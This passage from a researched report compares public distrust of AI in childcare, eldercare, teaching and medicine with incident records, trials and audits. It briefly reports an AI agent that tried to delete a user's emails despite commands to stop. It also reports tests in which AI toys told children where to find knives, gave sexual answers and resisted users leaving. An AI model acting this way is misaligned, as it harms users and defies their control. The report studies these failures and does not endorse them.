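Developers wrote mostly about faults in the model itself and rarely about what people might do with it. Academic and industry frameworks, which the team took from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had different gaps. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18 percent of the risks they listed, over four times their share of incidents, while misinformation made up only 6 percent. Specialists' expectations don't match the record of incidents, so the public wouldn't be unusual if its expectations didn't either.

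Within system safety, "AI pursuing its own goals" accounted for under 1 percent of recorded harms, or fewer than nine of the 869 incidents. The classification was too rough to measure a group that small. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on risks that people had already sorted, its labels matched theirs 83 percent of the time. At that rate, about 150 of the 869 incidents could be in the wrong category, although some of the mismatches reflected overlapping categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar method, using language models to classify the database's incidents, which are now too numerous for human reviewers. The tracker's developers acknowledge on the AI Incident Database website that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

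The figure is also old, and the incident numbers have more than doubled since January 2025. Atherton's batch includes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop. But it groups this case under the same theme as criminals who used AI to break into computers, so the theme's 11 incidents don't give an updated share of incidents in which AI pursued its own goals.

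### Harms that leave no report

Developers and the organisations that use AI often know most about its failures, but *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that they report too few. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, many incidents never become public. Journalists therefore decide much of what enters the records. Ledford gives the example of the Hollywood strikes, which received heavy coverage whether or not AI harmed entertainment workers more than workers in other sectors. But four of the five newest reports on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026 were notices from the organisations concerned: a hospital, a Japanese city, a medical chamber and a research institute.

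The records also leave out exposure, meaning how much people use AI. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55 percent rise may only reflect wider use. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But news coverage is the wrong denominator, because a month of articles about stock prices would lower that share without making anyone safer.

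Some victims never learn that there is anything to report. A rejected applicant gets much the same email whether or not the software assessed her fairly. The one hiring case in Atherton's batch is an allegation that Eightfold AI's tools scored applicants in secret. Infants and people with advanced dementia could not report a robot that mishandled them, so a relative would have to notice. When a hidden harm does surface, the count may still understate it, because a biased hiring tool could affect a million applicants and be recorded as one incident. The database counts Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users as one incident, and does the same for a couple whom scammers cheated with a fake picture of their lost puppy.

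Other harms have no date because they develop gradually. A pupil who relies on a chatbot may slowly stop working problems out, without any single event for a reporter to cover. The OECD's definition of an incident allows for a series of events, but its software adds articles to an incident for only four days. Rao and colleagues say systemic harms are scarce in the news partly because they develop slowly. Overreliance and loss of agency, for instance, make up 7 percent of the risks in the academic and industry frameworks but 2 percent of incidents.

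These gaps affect some roles more than others. A robot that dropped a child would injure an identifiable victim at a known time, and newspapers would probably cover it. Biased screening and poor tutoring are much easier to miss. If AI did equal harm in all three roles, the records would make childcare look worst, and the public also ranks it worst.

### When fear and the records share a source

Agreement between public distrust and the records is weaker evidence that distrust matches actual failures when both depend on news coverage. As an invented example, suppose AI harms 1,000 patients and 1,000 job applicants, and newspapers cover 50 of the medical cases and 5 of the hiring cases. A database built from the news would show ten times as much harm in medicine, and readers of the same newspapers would fear AI doctors more than AI recruiters. Their fear would match the database even though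 AI had harmed as many job applicants as patients.

A match between public distrust and the failure records is weak evidence that distrust follows real harm. Suppose the two would match 90 percent of the time if distrust followed real harm, and 80 percent of the time if it merely followed the news. Someone who first thought both explanations equally likely, and then saw a match, should raise the probability of the harm explanation from 50 to only 53 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

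Public fears may also affect which failures get recorded. An article on the AI Incident Database website notes that readers' interests could affect which incidents news outlets report. If people already dread robots near children, an editor has more reason to run a story about a robot that kicked a boy, and the event then enters the database as an incident.

However, it is unclear how much news drives distrust of AI, because the people in Pachur's data seem to have relied more on cases they knew of than on news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites research suggesting that coverage matters most for technologies people have little experience of. If so, the problem should be worse for robot carers than for chatbots.

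News about AI risk is also broader than news about AI incidents. Allaham's team used GPT-4o to find the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. About a quarter of the articles raised economic risks such as job loss, 13.6 percent raised privacy risks, and 13.0 percent raised discrimination. Existential risks, including loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

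In Rao's data, by comparison, socioeconomic and environmental harms together make up 4 percent of incidents. The categories differ, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the coverage warns about the future. Those articles can frighten readers without adding to the AI Incident Database, whose editors require a harm or near harm. People's fears could therefore differ from what the database records even if all those fears came from the news. The OECD's monitor is less useful for checking fears against actual harm, because it can count a forecast as a hazard. The OECD now labels it a "media discourse monitor". *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) tracks the share of coverage that 14 themes receive. A theme's share can fall because the harm became rarer or because news editors lost interest in it.

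### Evidence that does not start with a news story

An audit can reveal harms that victims can't see. Researchers can send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. They know how many applications they sent, so they can calculate a rate. But they choose which tools and which kinds of bias to test, and headlines may influence that choice.

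Randomised trials add the human baseline by giving some participants the AI and others a person or the usual service. They can also detect slow changes by following people for months, but they are poor at detecting rare, serious harm. If none of 300 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, roughly 3 / 300), which would be unacceptable for a childminder.

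Court files can contain internal documents that a company would not have published, because a judge can order the company to hand them over. But somebody must first suspect harm and have the means to sue, and the claims in a complaint are one side's allegations until a court tests them. The OECD plans to add court rulings to its monitor.

Device reports depend less on press coverage, because manufacturers have to file them whether or not a journalist writes about the problem. They still don't show how much the devices are used, and the FDA warns against using them alone to calculate or compare rates. News coverage of a device can also prompt reports from doctors and patients who would otherwise not have filed any.

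## Is distrust of AI in childcare and eldercare borne out?

Hardly any families or care homes have robots that feed or wash people, so there is almost no evidence on whether the fear of them is justified. Other kinds of AI are already used in care. Children have toys that talk, older people have fall detectors and companion robots, and officials have software that helps them decide which families to investigate or how many hours of help a disabled person gets. These systems have a record of failures, most of which involved no physical contact between a machine and a person.

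### What AI toys tell children

A typical AI toy is a stuffed animal or small robot that sends a child's words over the internet to a commercial chatbot and speaks the answer. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, could say only the thousands of lines that writers had scripted. A chatbot generates a new answer each time, so the manufacturer can't check every answer before selling the toy.

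Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy-safety report of the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. One could not stay connected to the internet. The researchers asked the other three where to find dangerous household objects, brought up adult topics and tried to say goodbye. Some conversations lasted up to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken over long exchanges.

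| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Adult topics in long conversations | When the user wanted to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Explicit sexual detail | Said goodbye and offered to talk again |
| Grok, a stuffed rocket | Plastic bags | Mostly deflected | Sometimes suggested another game |
| Miko 3, a robot on wheels | Matches, plastic bags | Too little memory for a long conversation | Sometimes protested or played a video |

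Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In short exchanges it gave a little information about adult topics and then changed the subject, but in long ones it introduced sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned. Miko 3's poor memory accidentally provided some protection, because nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. It was worse at letting users leave, and started a nursery-rhyme video when a researcher wanted to play with friends instead.

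OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy then stopped selling all its products during a safety audit. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys the following year. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives, and a bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first tests. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while in a mode meant to prevent new photos.

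Kumma's improvement suggests that better engineering can address some objections to AI toys, but Alilo's bunny suggests that parents can't count on manufacturers to provide it.

These tests show what a toy can say, but not how often a child will hear it. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, judged 27 percent of the outputs in its own toy tests inappropriate for children. The rate in ordinary play may be far lower. PIRG's researchers thought it unlikely that a child would ask about sex the way they did. An inappropriate answer also doesn't necessarily injure a child. For comparison, Murray and colleagues report that American emergency rooms treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries a year among children aged 14 and under, presumably mostly from toys that can't talk.

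Incident records can blur this difference. *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, counts Common Sense Media's findings as incidents that directly harmed children.

### What happens when children play with them

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, which also makes the Grok toy. Several children hugged or kissed Gabbo or said they loved it. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

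That last answer seems like a safeguard triggered at the wrong moment. If so, tightening the safeguards to block sexual content could make the toy respond more coldly to a child who wants comfort. Fourteen children are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers acknowledge that affection for a toy may be ordinary imagination. Still, the study documents a failure that testers would miss if they only checked whether toys talk about knives or sex.

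Parents seem to expect many of the failures that testers have found. Common Sense Media commissioned a poll of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under in December 2025. Nearly three in four worried that an AI toy might say something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe, 83 percent were at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information, and 79 percent worried about setting limits on use. The pollsters probably supplied the list of worries, which makes the agreement less impressive, because few parents will say that a danger to their child doesn't concern them.

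Parents' purchases may be more revealing. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that 49 percent of parents had bought an AI toy or were considering one, but only 19 percent would even somewhat like it to act as a companion. Similarly, most of Eriksson's participants saw no benefit in a robot that looks after children. Parents may accept AI as a toy but not as a substitute for a person, which would mean they distrust AI in that role rather than the technology itself.

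Lawmakers have been less willing to make that distinction. California has banned the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027, and New York has passed a five-year ban for children 12 and under that starts in February. The California bill, written by Senator Steve Padilla, passed the state Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to his office. But the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission was not applying its powers to AI in toys in early 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*. A bill that Congressman Blake Moore introduced in April 2026 would ban chatbots in toys and childcare articles nationwide.

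Amazon has also removed many AI toys and now requires brands to get approval before selling them, after more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to it in November 2026, as Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. The removals included products from Miko, although PIRG had found that the Miko 3 protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation. Measures like these apply to a whole category of toy, so a manufacturer gains little from fixing its product until someone sets a standard it can pass.

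### Software that flags families

Parents can choose whether to buy a talking bear, but not whether a child-welfare office uses software. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. According to the county's review of research on such tools (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), the developers analysed nearly 77,000 past reports, with 800 items of administrative data available for each, such as earlier reports about the family. They looked for patterns that predicted whether a judge would order a child's removal from home within two years.

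The tool uses the records of everyone involved in a new report to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is to investigate. If it is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

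The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, which is only an indirect measure of whether the child is in danger. Families that have often dealt with public services will also have left more data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the tool's early use, raises the concern that families could be at a disadvantage because they once asked the government for help.

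Staff decisions without the tool were not good either. Before the tool was introduced, staff dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. But these figures may make the software look better than it is. If the county used the model's own scores to decide which cases were high-risk, the figures measure how often staff disagreed with the model rather than how often staff were wrong.

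Researchers in California compared the 7 percent of children whom a similar model rated most at risk with an equally large group whom the existing manual assessment rated most at risk. In the model's group, 74.9 percent later went into foster care, against 50.3 percent in the other. The model was clearly better at predicting foster care, though foster care placements, too, partly reflect officials' decisions.

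Much of the public argument has been about race. Before the tool, staff investigated Black children more often than white children, and among the highest-risk reports the gap was 10.6 percentage points. Afterwards it was 1.8. The county's summary of a Stanford University evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), sets three studies side by side:

| Study | Reduction in racial gap in investigations | Reduction in racial gap in removals |
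|---|---|---|
| Stanford team, Allegheny County | 32% | 100% |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County | 46%* | 73%* |
| Randomised trial, Colorado | 50%* | Not reported |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The table's most striking result, the complete disappearance of the gap in removals, has no asterisk, so chance could explain it. The Colorado result is valuable because the trial assigned the tool at random, whereas in Allegheny County other policies changed at about the same time. Even in Colorado, *Better Together?* (2025), a paper on a field experiment with such a tool, describes some of its estimates of racial disparities as imprecise.

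*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the Allegheny tool on its own would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. This conclusion and the county's claim can both be true because they compare different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the racial gap was 10 points when staff had no tool, would have been 12 if the county had followed every score, and was 6 when staff used the scores with discretion. The county could truthfully say that introducing the tool narrowed the gap from 10 to 6, and its critics could truthfully say that staff had to correct the tool to get there.

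Staff do appear to correct the tool's errors. In the first year, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they couldn't see, more closely than the wrong ones on the screen. They evidently used other information they had about the family. Yet some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the score and didn't know which data the tool used.

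The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, audited the tool and found that households with a disabled member could also score as higher risk. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the developers could have made the tool less discriminatory without a meaningful loss of accuracy. This is a stronger criticism than pointing to a disparity, because it means the county did not have to accept the disparity to get an accurate tool.

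Youth Today reports that officials took the eight-month-old daughter of Andrew Hackney and his wife after she arrived at hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The parents and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities. According to the county, nobody sees the score after the decision to investigate, so it is unlikely to have directly affected the removal. It could still have affected the decision to investigate, and a family has no easy way to find out whether it did.

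The county has published rebuttals of press criticism, but the ACLU says it got no response when it asked the county to comment on its analysis. In its 2024 review, the county treats much of the opposition as a misunderstanding. It cites discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others expressed mostly negative views, and replies that they had not seen the evidence of narrowing racial gaps. That reply doesn't address two of their other complaints, which don't depend on how accurate the scores are: that the tool extended surveillance of families, and that the money would do more good if it went directly to families.

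The AI Incident Database records the alleged discrimination as a single incident, though the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

### Robots and algorithms in eldercare

Robots have a longer history in care for older people, especially in Japan, where the government has promoted them as an answer to staff shortages. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes his fieldwork in a Japanese care home that tried three of them. Staff soon stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, because it was cumbersome to wheel from room to room. Pepper, a humanoid that led exercises, needed a care worker beside it to get residents to join in. Staff also had to watch over two residents who used Paro, a robotic seal, because one grew so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and the other kept trying to strip off its fur.

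The robots added work in that home. Across many Japanese nursing homes, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* that homes that adopted robots tended to have more care workers and less difficulty keeping them. The two findings are compatible because a machine can make a job more bearable without saving labour. Neither supports the hope that robots will make up for staff shortages.

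Paro has modest benefits for residents. In a New Zealand trial with 40 residents, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) found that loneliness fell among those who spent time with the robotic seal, compared with those who had the usual activities. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran an Australian trial with 415 people who had dementia, and included a group who received the same seal with its robotics switched off. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one, but the groups did not differ on a standard scale of agitation. Some of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold.

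Fall detectors fail less visibly. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested 13 detection methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods caught only 57 percent of the falls, and they produced between 3 and 85 false alarms in a day of monitoring. Developers had usually tested such methods on volunteers who fell on purpose, which made the methods look better than they were. Detectors have had years to improve since then, but a more sensitive detector still sends a short-staffed night shift to more rooms where nothing has happened. The relevant comparison is with care without a detector, where a resident who falls may lie on the floor until somebody comes by.

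The best-documented harm came from software rather than a robot. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people on low incomes could receive. That year, the state began using an algorithm that sorted each person into a group with a set number of hours, based on answers an assessor entered into a long questionnaire. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and whose assessor could not explain the result.

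Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the lawsuit forced the state to show how the system worked. This revealed that the software supplier had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The software also failed to account properly for diabetes. A state court later stopped Arkansas from using the system. The state had reasonably wanted to replace inconsistent human judgement with something more objective. But unlike a nurse's mistake, which affects one patient at a time, the coding error affected everyone with the same condition, and each of them could see only that their own hours had gone down.

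### Cold hands, clumsy hands and no hands

People who face a particular system give reasons for distrust that match the real harms better than Eriksson's general survey would suggest. The survey asked about a robot that changes diapers, which partly explains why people pictured cold or clumsy hands when the real harm comes from conversation and paperwork. Their answers can't show what they think of a talking bear or a screening score. Parents who were asked about toys worried about conversation and data, and people in the Allegheny discussion groups worried about bias and surveillance.

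The worry that a robot caregiver would be cold is separate from the worry that it would be clumsy. In *Automation in Everyday Life*, a Pew Research Center survey from 2017, 59 percent of Americans said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member, and the most common reason was the lack of human touch or compassion. Gabbo's answer to a sad three-year-old is a small example of that lack of compassion. The worry about clumsiness is untested, because too few robots physically handle people for anyone to know how often they would hurt them.

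For the same reason, nobody can say whether the childcare robot deserves the public's much lower rating than the eldercare robot, so robot carers can't be used to test whether the public's ranking matches the ranking of actual failures. The systems in use are hard to rank because an obscene answer, an unnecessary investigation and a lost hour of home care can't be measured in a common unit. If severity counts for much, however, the Arkansas software should rank as worse than any of the toys, and a survey about robots would not have covered it.

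Judging whether the level of distrust matches the harm also requires a fair view of the people AI might replace or assist. In Yon and colleagues' review of care-home studies, about two-thirds of staff admitted to abusing or neglecting residents in the previous year. Rejecting a robot doesn't help a resident whose carers are overworked or cruel, though accepting one may not help much either if it ends up unused, as Hug did. Strong distrust may be reasonable where a child can't complain and a parent can't inspect the machine, but nobody has yet shown that it is proportionate to the harm.

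## Is distrust of AI in teaching borne out?

Students already use AI widely, and helping them with homework or studying is the only task in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) at which a growing share of US adults say AI is better than people. That share rose from 26 percent in 2023 to 29 percent. For driving and giving medical advice, fewer adults than before say AI is worse than a person, and more say the two are equal. On the whole, Americans still rate people above AI on every task in the survey. The share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year.

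In a 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, more than 70 percent of parents and teachers were concerned that AI may weaken students' academic skills (cited in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). Students are more hopeful, and about half say chatbots improve their learning (surveys cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes, 2026). These opinions don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can be very good at getting homework done and still leave the student knowing less.

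### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known experiment on this took place in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report giving nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first reviewed a topic with the whole class. Students then practised with the help the researchers had randomly assigned to their class: an ordinary chatbot, a modified one, or only their notes and textbook. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI. The researchers did this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice each time.

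Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The ordinary one solved problems on request, while the modified one had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints and withhold the answer. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent lower in the test. By Contractor and Reyes's conversion, the loss was 0.19 standard deviations, or about five marks out of 100. Students with the modified chatbot scored 127 percent higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the test. The safeguards prevented the loss, but the students' extra success in practice led to no measurable gain in learning.

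The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. A student who has just solved a page of problems with help has little reason to suspect they learned less, and homework marks would have misled a teacher too.

### Trials in which students learned more

Three trials from 2026 found that students who had used AI to learn did better in tests taken without it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where teachers built half of their mathematics lessons around a version of Google's chatbot designed for guided learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li,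 Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, which had 7,200 students in total. Classes in the comparison group got their tools a term later.

| Trial | Form of AI | Effect on tests without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot that gave hints | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary chatbot | +0.28 at once, +0.21 a week later |
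| Google | Chatbot in teacher-led lessons | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 |

A gain of 0.26 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But the estimates are imprecise. Li's team assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and its class-level result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a gain of 0.51. Google was also testing its own product. Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited most, so the lessons may have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

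Li and colleagues attribute their result to instructors, who know their students better than a distant designer does. That can't be the whole explanation, since Contractor and Reyes found a gain with a chatbot that nobody had adapted. How students use the chatbot seems to matter more. Contractor and Reyes read the conversations and found that 61 percent of those who used AI had it explain things, while 9 percent had it do the work. Essays by students who had it do the work were rated far above those by students without AI, but this advantage had vanished a week later, when everybody wrote unaided. That group had only about seven students, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from six experiments, reviewed in the same paper, in which randomly chosen learners were steered towards using a chatbot as a tutor. In four of them, these learners did better in later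 tests than those who used the same chatbot without steering.

Good safeguards don't guarantee that students learn more. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports on a course in mathematical proof where an AI tutor raised homework scores but not exam scores. Still, across 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled, including the Turkish one, students with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average than students without it.

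An hour with an AI tutor also seems to raise test scores about as much as an hour with a human tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor by video, or an hour of unrelated videos. Participants took practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after. AI tutoring added about six percentage points compared with the videos, and the difference between AI and human tutors was under one point. The two were statistically equivalent in mathematics and in the combined results, but the study could not establish this for the verbal section. The researchers work for a company, Handshake AI. They tested people straight after the session, so the results are little evidence of what would happen over a school year, but they do undermine the objection that a machine can't teach. For a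 family that can't afford a human tutor at $75 an hour, the alternative to AI is often no tutor.

### When students choose how to use it

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most students used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it. At home, a student can use AI to finish sooner and do something else, so the researchers don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

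Strömberg and colleagues studied students who chose for themselves whether to use AI. Using up to 30 months of records for 26,811 students in one Chinese county, they compared how scores changed among those who started using AI and those who never did. Within six months, homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Scores fell by 18 percent in the college entrance exam and 24 percent in the high-school entrance exam, and these losses took about two years to appear in full. No trial described above lasted long enough to detect losses that develop this slowly.

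About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI, and the losses were concentrated among these faster users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results. This fits the Turkish experiment, but nobody assigned AI at random in China, and a pupil who loses interest in school may both start using AI and do worse in exams. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* raises a similar possibility, that some pupils turned to AI when their parents left to work elsewhere. According to the report, this probably explains only a small part of the fall. The estimated penalty shrank from around 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in mid-2025, even though the chatbots had improved. Pupils or teachers may be learning to use them better.

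*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, instead of asking students whether they use AI. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which are harder to hand over. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 percent among college students and 31 percent among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. The gap did not appear in supervised assessments, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

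Students had apparently become worse at word problems. On supervised questions that tested whether they remembered earlier material, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent of answers had been correct before, a fall of that size would leave about 53 percent correct. This result is based on fewer than 7,000 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be as small as 2 percent or as large as 44 percent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

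Incident records tend to miss gradual harms such as lost practice, but the Chinese study gave journalists something to report. The OECD's monitor has an entry based on that study, *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026).

### How detectors accuse honest students

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay can run it through detection software, which estimates how closely the text resembles AI writing. One common clue is predictable wording, because language models tend to use likely words. Honest students with a plain style or a small vocabulary also use likely words, so the software can mistake their work for AI writing.

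When few students cheat, even a fairly accurate AI detector can flag more innocent students than guilty ones. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, with a detector that flags 80 percent of the AI essays and 2 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 80 AI essays and 18 honest ones (2 percent of 900), so about 18 percent of the accused students are innocent. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector will flag 16 of those and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of the accused students are innocent.

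The risk to a student also builds up over a degree. If each honest essay has a 2 percent chance of being falsely flagged, a student who writes 20 of them has a 33 percent chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In practice, a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once will probably do so again, so the false flags would fall on fewer students.

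Non-native English speakers may be especially likely to be wrongly accused of using AI. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made hardly any mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12 percent. Those detectors are now old, and their error rates shouldn't be applied to current software.

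Contractor and Reyes used a newer detector, Pangram. It flagged 86 percent of the text from students who had AI do the work, but also 6.6 percent of the text from students who were not allowed to use AI. The 6.6 percent probably includes some cheating as well as false alarms, and it is a share of text rather than of essays, so it can't replace the 2 percent in the example. Pangram also flagged 21 percent of the text from students who had mainly asked the chatbot to explain things. Some of them may have pasted in a few sentences, and a teacher who sees only the flag can't tell them from students who had AI write the whole essay.

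Nobody knows how many students have been falsely accused, because most disciplinary cases are private and it is hard for a student to prove that they wrote something alone.

### Grades from a machine

Essay-scoring software typically learns from essays that people have already marked. It finds features that go with high marks, such as length and varied vocabulary, and uses them to predict the mark a person would give. A writer can therefore get a high score by including those features, even if the essay makes no sense. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that generated pompous, meaningless essays, and scoring software gave them high marks.

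Essay-scoring software can agree with human markers on average and still treat some groups differently. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012), a study of two large admissions tests, found that machine and human scores were very similar for most groups. However, the machine gave higher scores than human markers did to test-takers from mainland China. Scoring software can therefore favour some of the writers whom a biased AI detector would hurt.

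The most notorious case of automated grading came in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed a way to award grades without them. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, a statistical formula replaced the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from its results in previous years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results. The grades were then given out in rank order, so an outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was unlikely to get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

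The formula lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' grades. After protests, the government abandoned it within days and used the teachers' more generous grades, which raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* to about 38 percent, from 25 percent the year before. The formula had kept national standards steadier than the teachers did, but many pupils objected to being judged by their school's record, and a more accurate formula of the same kind would not have resolved that objection. The formula used ordinary statistics rather than AI in the modern sense, but the case shows that people can have good reason to oppose automated grading even when the national results look right.

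### Which harms people have noticed

Eriksson's participants rated a robot lecturer slightly below neutral and grading without human review lower still. The events of 2020 give some support to their objection to unreviewed grading. Robot lecturers are too rare to have a comparable record, and more people called them unnatural than risky. The harm with the most evidence is lost practice, which happens when students use a chatbot on their own and no one has assigned it to teach them.

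The poll suggests that parents and teachers have noticed this harm, although asking about weakened skills encourages people to agree. Contractor and Reyes asked students more openly how AI affects learning in college, and 43 percent of the answers they could classify mentioned using it to skip the work. Students are worse at judging the effect on themselves. In the experiment, those who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Those who had been allowed it guessed a gain of 3.0.

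False accusations are a separate danger, and worry about lost practice may make them more likely. A school that fears its students are using AI to do their homework has more reason to buy a detector, which can wrongly flag students who did the work themselves.

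## Is distrust of AI in medicine borne out?

Patients often can't tell whether AI has played a part in their care. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 16 percent said a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had and 46 percent weren't sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Yet over 80 percent of the doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI at work, mostly for paperwork and summaries. Many patients have presumably been exposed to medical AI without knowing it, so they can't have based their opinions on how well it worked.

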